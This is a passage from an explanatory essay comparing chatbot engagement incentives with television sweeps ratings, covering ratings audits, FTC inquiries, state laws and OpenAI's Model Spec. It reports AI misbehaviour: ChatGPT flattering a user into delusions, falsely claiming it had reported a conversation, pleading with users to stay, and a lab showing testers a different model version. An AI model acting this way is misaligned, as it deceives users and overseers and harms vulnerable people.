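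The model fitted the records much worse when it assumed that the chatbot had no influence on the user. This doesn't prove causation, since a worsening manic episode, for instance, could change what both sides wrote. Mehta and colleagues also note that radio and television have long shaped the content of people's delusions without necessarily causing them. A viewer may believe that a newsreader is sending secret messages, but the newsreader can't reply that this is correct and ask what the messages mean, as a chatbot can.

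### Allan Brooks and the lack of witnesses

Anyone with a video recorder could check what a station showed during a sweep. Westword taped four Denver newscasts every night for a week and published what it found, and rival stations could watch the same broadcasts. Usually only one person sees a chatbot conversation, and that person may be in no condition to judge it.

Allan Brooks was a 47-year-old father in Toronto with no psychiatric history. According to a case summary by Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues for a psychiatry podcast's website, he began by discussing thought experiments with ChatGPT and came to believe he had discovered a mathematical formula that would change the world. He repeatedly asked whether the discovery was real, and ChatGPT assured him more than fifty times that it was.

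Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, later read the transcripts, which run to more than a million words, with Brooks's permission. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) describes how ChatGPT encouraged Brooks for nearly a month to believe that he had found critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world was in his hands. ChatGPT also urged him to report the weaknesses to the US National Security Agency. This happened in May 2025, after OpenAI had withdrawn the flattering GPT-4o update, so that update can't be the whole explanation.

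When Brooks realised what had happened, he asked ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI. ChatGPT replied that it had done so and that staff would review the case as a serious incident. But it could not send such reports, as OpenAI confirmed to Adler. Brooks then wrote to the company's support team himself. The first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him. The second was a general message about chatbots' mistakes, and a third attempt was no more successful.

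OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages in the transcripts, according to Adler. So a company can detect at least some of these conversations if it looks for them, while outsiders depend on somebody like Brooks coming forward. Engagement metrics can be very misleading in such cases. Brooks exchanged more than 30,000 words a day with ChatGPT for most of a month, so he would have looked like one of its most satisfied users. One case can't show how common such episodes are, or whether Brooks would have become deluded without ChatGPT.

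Even an outsider who reads the conversation may not recognise manipulation. Jiang and colleagues trained programs to identify replies that exploited a customer's situation, and the best were right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. General-purpose models without this training averaged 62% at most. A television viewer could at least recognise a sweeps stunt from the promotion beforehand.

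### How an average hides a minority

Suppose a company gives a new version of its chatbot to 10 million people and keeps another 10 million on the old one. Half of the people on the old version return the next day. The new version draws 0.1% of its users, or 10,000 people, into a harmful spiral, and they now return every day. That adds 5,000 return visits, since half of them would have returned anyway. The other users like the new version slightly better and add 15,000. The return rate rises from 50% to 50.2%, and a quarter of the increase comes from the people the new version harmed.

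If those 10,000 people had all stopped using the chatbot instead, the return rate would still have risen, to 50.1%, so the company would release the new version either way.

Counting messages would make the harm look even more like success. Suppose an ordinary user sends ten messages a day and a harmed user sends 100. The heaviest user in the records Moore and colleagues collected averaged about 208 messages a day, counting both sides, so 100 from the user alone is possible. If one user in a thousand were harmed, the total number of messages would rise by 0.9%.

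Users' ratings can mislead in the same way. In *Who's in Charge?*, a study led by researchers at Anthropic, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude to look for conversations in which a chatbot might distort users' beliefs, or make moral judgements or personal decisions for them. Among the conversations users rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of this received a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

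Users gave lower ratings when they noticed the harm. Some people sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had written, then regretted it because it didn't sound like them. Those conversations received far fewer thumbs-up than average. But conversations in which people seemed to have adopted a false belief received more than average, presumably because they didn't know it was false. Few users rate their conversations, and the study couldn't show how the same people would have rated a more careful reply. Still, a company that relied on ratings would be most likely to miss the harms that users didn't notice.

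The same study used 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week of December 2025 to estimate how common the risks were. About one in 1,300 (0.076%) had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, and about one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. At those rates, Sharma and colleagues calculate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of the first kind and 300,000 of the second.

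OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates by user instead. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converted these into numbers of people, using ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time. The last column applies the same rates to a billion users, a number ChatGPT has since passed.

| Possible sign in a given week | Share of users | Of 800 million | Of 1 billion |
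|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 700,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |

The rows overlap, so they can't be added to get a total. They also don't show how many people ChatGPT harmed. Any group of 800 million includes many people in crisis, and some of them may have opened ChatGPT for that reason.

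Rare conditions are hard to count as well. Suppose 700 people in a million show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that finds all of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others will flag about 1,000 people by mistake, along with the 700. OpenAI warns that small changes in how it measures such cases could change its estimates considerably.

### What individual replies can do better

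A broadcast can't answer a question that only one viewer has. A news report on a drug's side effects has to suit everybody, while a chatbot can take account of the other medicines a person is taking. Vecchione and colleagues interviewed someone who had moved to the United States and used ChatGPT for advice that fitted American culture.

Some evidence suggests that such conversations can help people in distress. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial among American adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders. Those who used a therapy chatbot had significantly fewer symptoms afterwards than those on a waiting list. *On ChatGPT Psychosis and LLM Sycophancy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses another study, in which 3% of chatbot users volunteered that the chatbot had stopped them from attempting suicide. That study's data are self-reported and date from late 2021, before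 ChatGPT existed.

Tappin argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that whether a chatbot harms or helps someone depends on what would have happened without it. A flattering chatbot may harm a person who could have talked to a sensible friend instead, but help one who would have spent the night alone with the same thoughts. An average over both could show no effect, hiding both the harm and the benefit.

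A more personal reply is not always better. In *Personalization Double Binds*, Wang, Beeghly and colleagues point out that people from different cultures may want a chatbot to suggest different food but not different jobs.

### One model behind every conversation

Chatbots still resemble broadcasting in that a single model serves all its users. Memory and instructions change the text the model receives, but its training is the same for everyone. OpenAI's flattering update therefore reached ChatGPT's users within two days, and the company could withdraw it for all of them at once.

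The records of the 19 harmed users also have more in common than might be expected of private conversations. Nine contain novel pseudoscientific theories, nine discuss whether AI is sentient, and six involve rituals, such as special greetings meant to check that the chatbot was still the same one. Patterns common in GPT-4o's replies may explain some of the similarity. The way the researchers found participants may also explain some of it, since members of one support group may have sought it out because they had similar experiences.

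A company can also correct a fault for every user by updating the model they share. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that an update to GPT-5 had reduced unsatisfactory replies in difficult mental health conversations by an estimated 65%. On a deliberately hard set of more than 1,000 test conversations, the share of satisfactory replies rose from 27% to 92%. A television network could not have changed what it said to hundreds of thousands of troubled viewers without changing the programme for everyone else.

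Outsiders can also study a shared model by sending it the same questions and counting how often it flatters or teases. This works for habits that appear with every user. Williams and colleagues also trained a single chatbot for everyone, but a tester would have found its harmful behaviour only by writing to it as one of the 2%.

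## Who checks the numbers and who limits the behaviour

Outsiders can test how a chatbot replies, but they can't see the usage figures its maker collects. In television, auditors checked the ratings, but hardly anybody had the power to limit what stations broadcast. Auditors could check whether 26,100 homes had watched a report on deadly salad bars, but not whether the station should have shown it.

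### How the Media Rating Council works

Oren Harris, a congressman from Arkansas, opened an investigation into the accuracy of broadcast ratings in 1960. His committee held public hearings from March 1963 to September 1964 and delivered a 22-page report in January 1966, according to PPC Land's *Media Rating Council*. The committee advised against government regulation, which it thought would burden the government and probably achieve no more than effective self-regulation by the industry.

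By then the industry had set up the Broadcast Rating Council, now the Media Rating Council (MRC). Its first standards took effect in March 1964 and included a rule, printed in Sponsor (1964), that ratings companies should constantly try to control bias, distortion and human error. Agreements between competitors on common rules can break antitrust law, so the Justice Department reviewed the arrangement that July and found no violation.

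In *Written Testimony of George W. Ivie* (2009), the MRC's director explained to Congress how accreditation works. A ratings company volunteers for it. An accounting firm then audits the company at least once a year, checking how it draws its sample, recruits homes, edits the data and calculates the ratings. The audit report can run to 400 pages. A committee of MRC members reviews it and votes, and the full board makes the final decision.

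The ratings company pays for the audit, but the MRC's income comes from its members, most of whom paid $12,500 a year in 2009. Members include broadcasters, advertisers and advertising agencies, but companies that produce ratings can't join. Broadcasters benefit from high ratings and advertisers from low ones, so each side has a reason to look for errors that favour the other.

The public learns little from this process. Members sign confidentiality agreements, and the MRC normally announces only whether it has granted, denied, suspended or withdrawn accreditation. But an accredited company must tell its customers its response rates, its editing procedures and the errors in its published reports. Ivie also thought that people at the ratings companies worked more carefully because they knew an auditor might check their work.

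The MRC can't force a company to change. In the mid-2000s, the sponsor of a bill told a U.S. Senate hearing that the bill would make Nielsen accept the auditors' changes whenever its ratings fell below minimum standards of accuracy. The bill never became law. In September 2021 the MRC suspended its accreditation of Nielsen's national ratings after networks complained that the company had undercounted viewers during the pandemic. Networks and advertisers kept using the ratings because no alternative was as well established, and Nielsen regained the accreditation in 2023.

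A sweeps stunt could pass the strictest MRC audit because the extra viewers were real. The unusual programme made the rating misleading, and other rules dealt with that.

### Hypoing and "NBC Nitely News"

*Hypoing* is unusual promotion or programming meant to inflate ratings during a survey. In 1965 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles unfair and deceptive business practices, issued guidelines against it. They told broadcasters not to try to increase their audience only during a survey by running special contests, changing their usual programmes or advertising unusually heavily.

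Read literally, this covers most sweeps stunts, but stations ran them openly for decades and newspapers previewed them. One difficulty was proving the purpose of a stunt. A network could answer that it showed its best films in November because people stay at home then, and that it is supposed to show films that attract viewers.

Nielsen relied mainly on disclosure. It could note in the ratings book that a station had run a contest or other unusual promotion during the survey, and leave buyers to decide how far to discount the rating. Appeals to diary keepers were more serious because they could change what a household wrote down without changing what it watched.

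Networks used a different trick to raise their national ratings, which Nielsen collected all year. In July 2017 The Wall Street Journal reported that NBC had listed its evening newscast as "NBC Nitely News" on the Friday before a holiday weekend, when few people were watching. Nielsen's system treated the misspelled title as a separate programme and left that night out of the average for *NBC Nightly News*. ABC and CBS had done the same with their own newscasts.

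Suppose a newscast has 8 million viewers on four nights and 6 million on Friday. Its average for the week is 7.6 million, but leaving out Friday raises it to 8 million, an increase of about 5%. The network gets the higher average without gaining viewers or airing a special programme. Continuous measurement had ended the fixed survey dates, but the networks found a way to choose which nights counted. A careful buyer could still look up the Friday figure under the odd title.

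### What inflated ratings cost advertisers

Neil Hickey of the *Columbia Journalism Review*, in an article republished by AlterNet, called the sweeps a fraud that cheated advertisers. Forrest Carr, a news director in Tampa, told him the system was "completely artificial". Hickey proposed the people meter as a remedy.

In the earlier example of a newscast that charges $50 per rating point, a stunt that raises its rating in the book from 9 to 10 earns the station an extra $39,000 a quarter. Its advertisers overpay by the same amount, because they pay $500 for each commercial that is worth $450.

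Experienced buyers could partly protect themselves. If they knew that every book in the market overstated ratings by the same proportion, they could offer $45 a point and pay the right price. But this would hurt a station that ran no stunts, because its book would show its true rating of 9, and at $45 a point it would get $405 for an audience worth $450. Discounting may therefore have given the remaining honest stations a reason to start stunting, which helps to explain why a practice that everyone in the business knew about was so hard to stop.

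Advertisers objected to paying for viewers who weren't watching in December, but they had no particular reason to object to frightening stories, such as those about salad bars, if the stories kept the audience all year.

### Why the law left sensational programmes alone

The First Amendment protects frightening and trivial news as well as serious news, and the Communications Act forbids the FCC, the broadcasting regulator, from censoring programmes. The FCC's rules on indecency cover sexual and excretory material, so they don't apply to a misleading report on killer mould.

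The FCC does license stations, which may have been an indirect check. The former newsman Ted Koppel, quoted in the FCC report's chapter *Television*, argued that network executives once feared losing their licences if they neglected the public interest, and kept unprofitable news divisions partly to show that they hadn't. In Koppel's account, this changed after CBS's *60 Minutes*, launched in 1968, made a profit and the networks began to expect profits from news. Others explain the networks' earlier commitment to news differently. Even if Koppel is right, the fear of losing a licence would have encouraged networks to broadcast some news without determining how sober it had to be.

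In 1978 the FTC tried to use its powers over advertising to protect viewers, proposing limits on television advertisements for sugary foods during children's programmes. *The Washington Post* mocked the agency as a "great national nanny", and Congress cut back its powers. Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026), an opinion piece by Keith Fentonmiller, describes a second case, from 2004, in which the FTC declined to challenge Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced" as false advertising. The FTC's chairman, Timothy Muris, explained that the agency would have had to evaluate the news itself, a task the First Amendment leaves to the public.

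### Nobody outside audits a chatbot's usage figures

A chatbot maker does the jobs of both Nielsen and the station. It counts its own users, defines what an active user is, and decides what to change when the figures are poor. Investors rely on the number of users, so a company that made up its user numbers could face a fraud claim. But no outside body checks a chatbot's retention or conversation lengths the way the MRC checks ratings.

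Advertising may bring in auditors, because ChatGPT's advertisers will want to know that people rather than automated programs saw their advertisements. The MRC already has relevant experience, since accounting firms were auditing counts of internet advertisements for it by 2009.

Such an audit would protect advertisers, but it would do little to stop chatbots from flattering users or pleading with them to stay when they say goodbye. An advertiser who pays for a place in a conversation gets what it paid for even if the chatbot prolonged that conversation by unfair means. Television advertisers opposed inflated ratings because they paid more as a result. A chatbot's manipulation usually harms the user instead, who can't see the A/B tests and may enjoy the flattery.

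### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

On 10 September 2025 the FTC used its power to demand information from companies without accusing them of wrongdoing. The FTC's *Resolution Directing Use of Compulsory Process to Collect Information* covers chatbots that act as companions and focuses mainly on children. The FTC asks how companies "monetize user engagement", how they develop and approve characters, and how they test for harm before and after release. The answers would fill many gaps in the evidence on why chatbots flatter users and plead with them to stay.

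The FTC gave seven chatbot companies 45 days to detail their child safety measures, PPC Land's *FTC orders seven AI chatbot companies to detail child safety measures* reported. The companies were Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. More than a year later, the FTC doesn't appear to have published any findings.

The FTC opened a separate investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2026 and sent both companies subpoenas in October. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the agency wants documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards. No public information connects these subpoenas with the 2025 inquiry.

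A policy statement that the FTC proposed in July 2026 could matter more for engagement, although the agency wrote it with other concerns in mind. Under the statement, developers would probably be guilty of deceptive advertising if they steered a chatbot's replies towards aims that users don't expect. The FTC reasons that companies market chatbots as helpful, so people expect answers that are as accurate as possible. By the same reasoning, a company that secretly trained its chatbot to prolong conversations would be deceiving its users.

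Fentonmiller objects that the FTC's "steering" is what the Supreme Court calls editing. The court has given video games full First Amendment protection and has treated a platform's choice of what to show as editorial judgement. The FTC would let companies avoid liability by clearly disclosing their other aims, but he doubts that disclosure works. His example is a chatbot that declares its Catholic point of view and also promises the truth. Users could easily struggle to reconcile the two statements, and the company might face a charge for doing what it had advertised.

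Another weakness of disclosure is that a company could write "we may adjust replies to improve your experience" and carry on optimising for engagement. People who already know that a chatbot flatters them often keep using it.

### What the state laws forbid

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, was the first state law written largely for companion chatbots' effects on children. It applies to systems "capable of meeting a user's social needs", so it clearly covers an artificial girlfriend and may cover a general assistant, depending on how people use it. The law requires:

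- a notice that the chatbot is artificial, if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human
- a procedure for dealing with talk of suicide or self-harm
- for users the company knows to be minors, a reminder at least every three hours to take a break
- reasonable measures to keep sexually explicit images from those minors

An early version of the bill went much further, requiring companies to take reasonable steps to keep chatbots from giving unpredictable rewards or "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates". The legislature removed this requirement before passing the law. Taken literally, the rule against encouraging engagement might have outlawed good answers, since people ask more questions of a chatbot that answers well. The remaining rules are much easier to obey and check, but they do little about engagement. For example, a reminder after three hours won't stop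 a chatbot from pleading with a child who says goodbye after ten minutes.

SB 243 lets people who have suffered harm sue for at least $1,000 per violation, and Mills (2026) notes in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* that they need not wait for a regulator. New York's law, in force since November 2025, leaves enforcement to the state's attorney general, but its reminders that the chatbot isn't human also apply to adults. Mills also counts Connecticut's SB 5 among the laws that restrict companion apps.

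Washington and Oregon passed laws in 2026 that deal with manipulation more directly, mainly to protect minors. Both take effect in January 2027. Washington's law covers "manipulative engagement techniques", such as excessive praise meant to prolong use, or pretended loneliness or guilt when a child tries to leave. Oregon's has similar rules. Naming particular acts makes these laws more workable than a ban on encouraging engagement, but a list can miss effective tactics. In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, people kept talking longest when the chatbot promised "one more thing" before they left, which doesn't involve pretending to be lonely or hurt.

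### What OpenAI's Model Spec promises

OpenAI also limits its chatbots' behaviour through its Model Spec, a public document that describes how it wants its models to behave. In September 2025 it added a section called "No other objectives", which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as a commitment to optimise replies for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site".

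The word "non-beneficial" leaves room for time that OpenAI considers beneficial. The company would have to decide what counts as beneficial, and the logs don't show whether a reply helped. OpenAI also acknowledges that the Spec describes the model, not the whole product. A target of 5% more daily users, like the one in the "Code Orange" memo, is a business decision that the Spec doesn't govern.

In October 2025 OpenAI added a more specific section, "Respect real-world ties", which discourages language that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the chatbot. OpenAI gave the section the highest level of authority, so a developer who builds a companion app on an OpenAI model isn't supposed to be able to switch it off. In August 2026 the company added further guidance on how models should relate to teenagers.

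OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists five underlying values, and engagement isn't among them. The closest is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A chatbot that withholds a stylist's mistake to get another message weakens that ability.

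In the new text, OpenAI also warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval". The model should consider how users might respond with more information or time to think, then leave the decision to them. Mowshowitz (2026), who quotes this passage in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with the old and found them similar in practice, with the strictest rules unchanged, so there is no sign that OpenAI has abandoned its commitment on revenue and time.

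Judging a chatbot by what its users would approve of on reflection is clearly better than judging it by their thumbs-up ratings. But reflective approval is much harder to measure, and a company under pressure will be tempted to fall back on what it can count.

*SpecEval* (2025) points out that OpenAI's written rules for its models, the Model Spec, already discouraged sycophancy when the company released a flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025. OpenAI says its models don't yet fully follow the document, and that training can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with it.

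### Tests by outsiders

*SpecEval* tries to check such promises from outside. The researchers took more than 100 statements from the published rules of several developers, wrote prompts to test them, and used each developer's own model to judge whether the replies complied. Across 16 models, they found gaps in compliance of up to 20%. Using the developer's own model makes it hard for the company to dismiss the judgements as hostile, but a model that can't recognise flattery in its own replies will wrongly rate them as compliant.

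DarkBench, which Kran and colleagues published in 2025, is the best-known test for manipulative design in chatbots. It has 660 prompts in six categories, including sycophancy and "user retention", which means trying to make the user feel the chatbot is a friend. Language models classified the replies of 14 chatbots, flagging manipulative behaviour in 48% on average but sycophancy in only 13%. They flagged Meta's Llama 3 70B in 97% of the user retention tests.

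These figures describe models from 2024, which their makers have since replaced several times, so they don't show how today's chatbots behave. The low rate of sycophancy also seems to conflict with the 51% of cases in which the models that Cheng and colleagues tested endorsed bad behaviour, but the two tests define sycophancy differently. A prompt from a lonely person looking for a friend also invites a warm reply, and people would disagree about whether that reply is manipulative or just polite.

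Some outside testers judge a whole product. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Common Sense Media, an American child-safety group, tested ChatGPT's version for teenagers in October 2026 and found that it failed in five key areas. The result is current and parents can use it, but it is a judgement on safety in general and doesn't measure how strongly the chatbot encourages teenagers to keep talking.

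OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced a benchmark for emotional reliance, and in March 2026 the company published a set of tests covering the Model Spec. Outsiders can study these tests, but OpenAI chooses what to measure and when to report it.

None of these tests can show why a company kept a habit, which only its internal records would reveal.

### Which television checks could carry over

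The confidential audit is the part of the television system most worth copying. Nielsen had trade secrets too, so the MRC let auditors see everything while the public learned only the result. Auditors at a chatbot company could inspect which figures it used to decide A/B tests, what its reward models rewarded, and what staff knew before each release. They could then state publicly whether the company's claims about its aims were true.

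The MRC worked because Congress had threatened to regulate and because the people who bought ratings wanted to trust them. Chatbot makers face some pressure from legislators, but no organised group of customers demands to see their retention data. A voluntary scheme would therefore probably attract the companies with the least to hide. The MRC's record with Nielsen also suggests that suspending a company's accreditation does it little harm if its customers have no alternative.

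Applied to chatbots, the rule against hypoing would mean that a company should not show testers a version that ordinary users won't get. Meta showed testers such a version on a leaderboard in 2025. The misspelled newscasts suggest that a company should also publish how it defines an active user and keep to that definition.

Privacy limits what auditors can examine. Nielsen's diary households had agreed to report what they watched, but ChatGPT's users haven't agreed to let auditors read their private conversations. Much of an audit could use totals and internal documents instead. Auditors could also test the chatbot themselves, provided they sometimes posed as the few vulnerable users it might treat differently. Protecting children is harder, because a company can treat minors differently only if it knows which users are minors. Italy has fined Replika €5 million under European privacy law,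 partly over its age checks, but strict checks require collecting more personal data from everyone.

The free-speech objection is strongest against rules about what a chatbot may say, though its force is still uncertain. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, in a case about a boy who had killed himself after using Character.AI, declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties later settled, so no higher court reviewed the question. Rules about what a company says of its own product are easier to defend. Fentonmiller, despite his criticism, approves of the FTC's action against a firm that exaggerated what its "robot lawyer" could do. If a company states that it doesn't optimise for time spent, a regulator can check that statement against the company's records without judging the chatbot's replies.

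This also avoids much of the difficulty of defining manipulation. "You're leaving already?" may be a trick or ordinary friendliness, and a regulator who had to sort such sentences would make many mistakes. The regulator could more easily establish that a company tested two replies to a user's goodbye, saw that one got users to send more messages, and kept it even though its staff had called it manipulative.

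An auditor reading OpenAI's records of the GPT-4o update would have found a decision much like this one. Journalists later had to reconstruct it from interviews.
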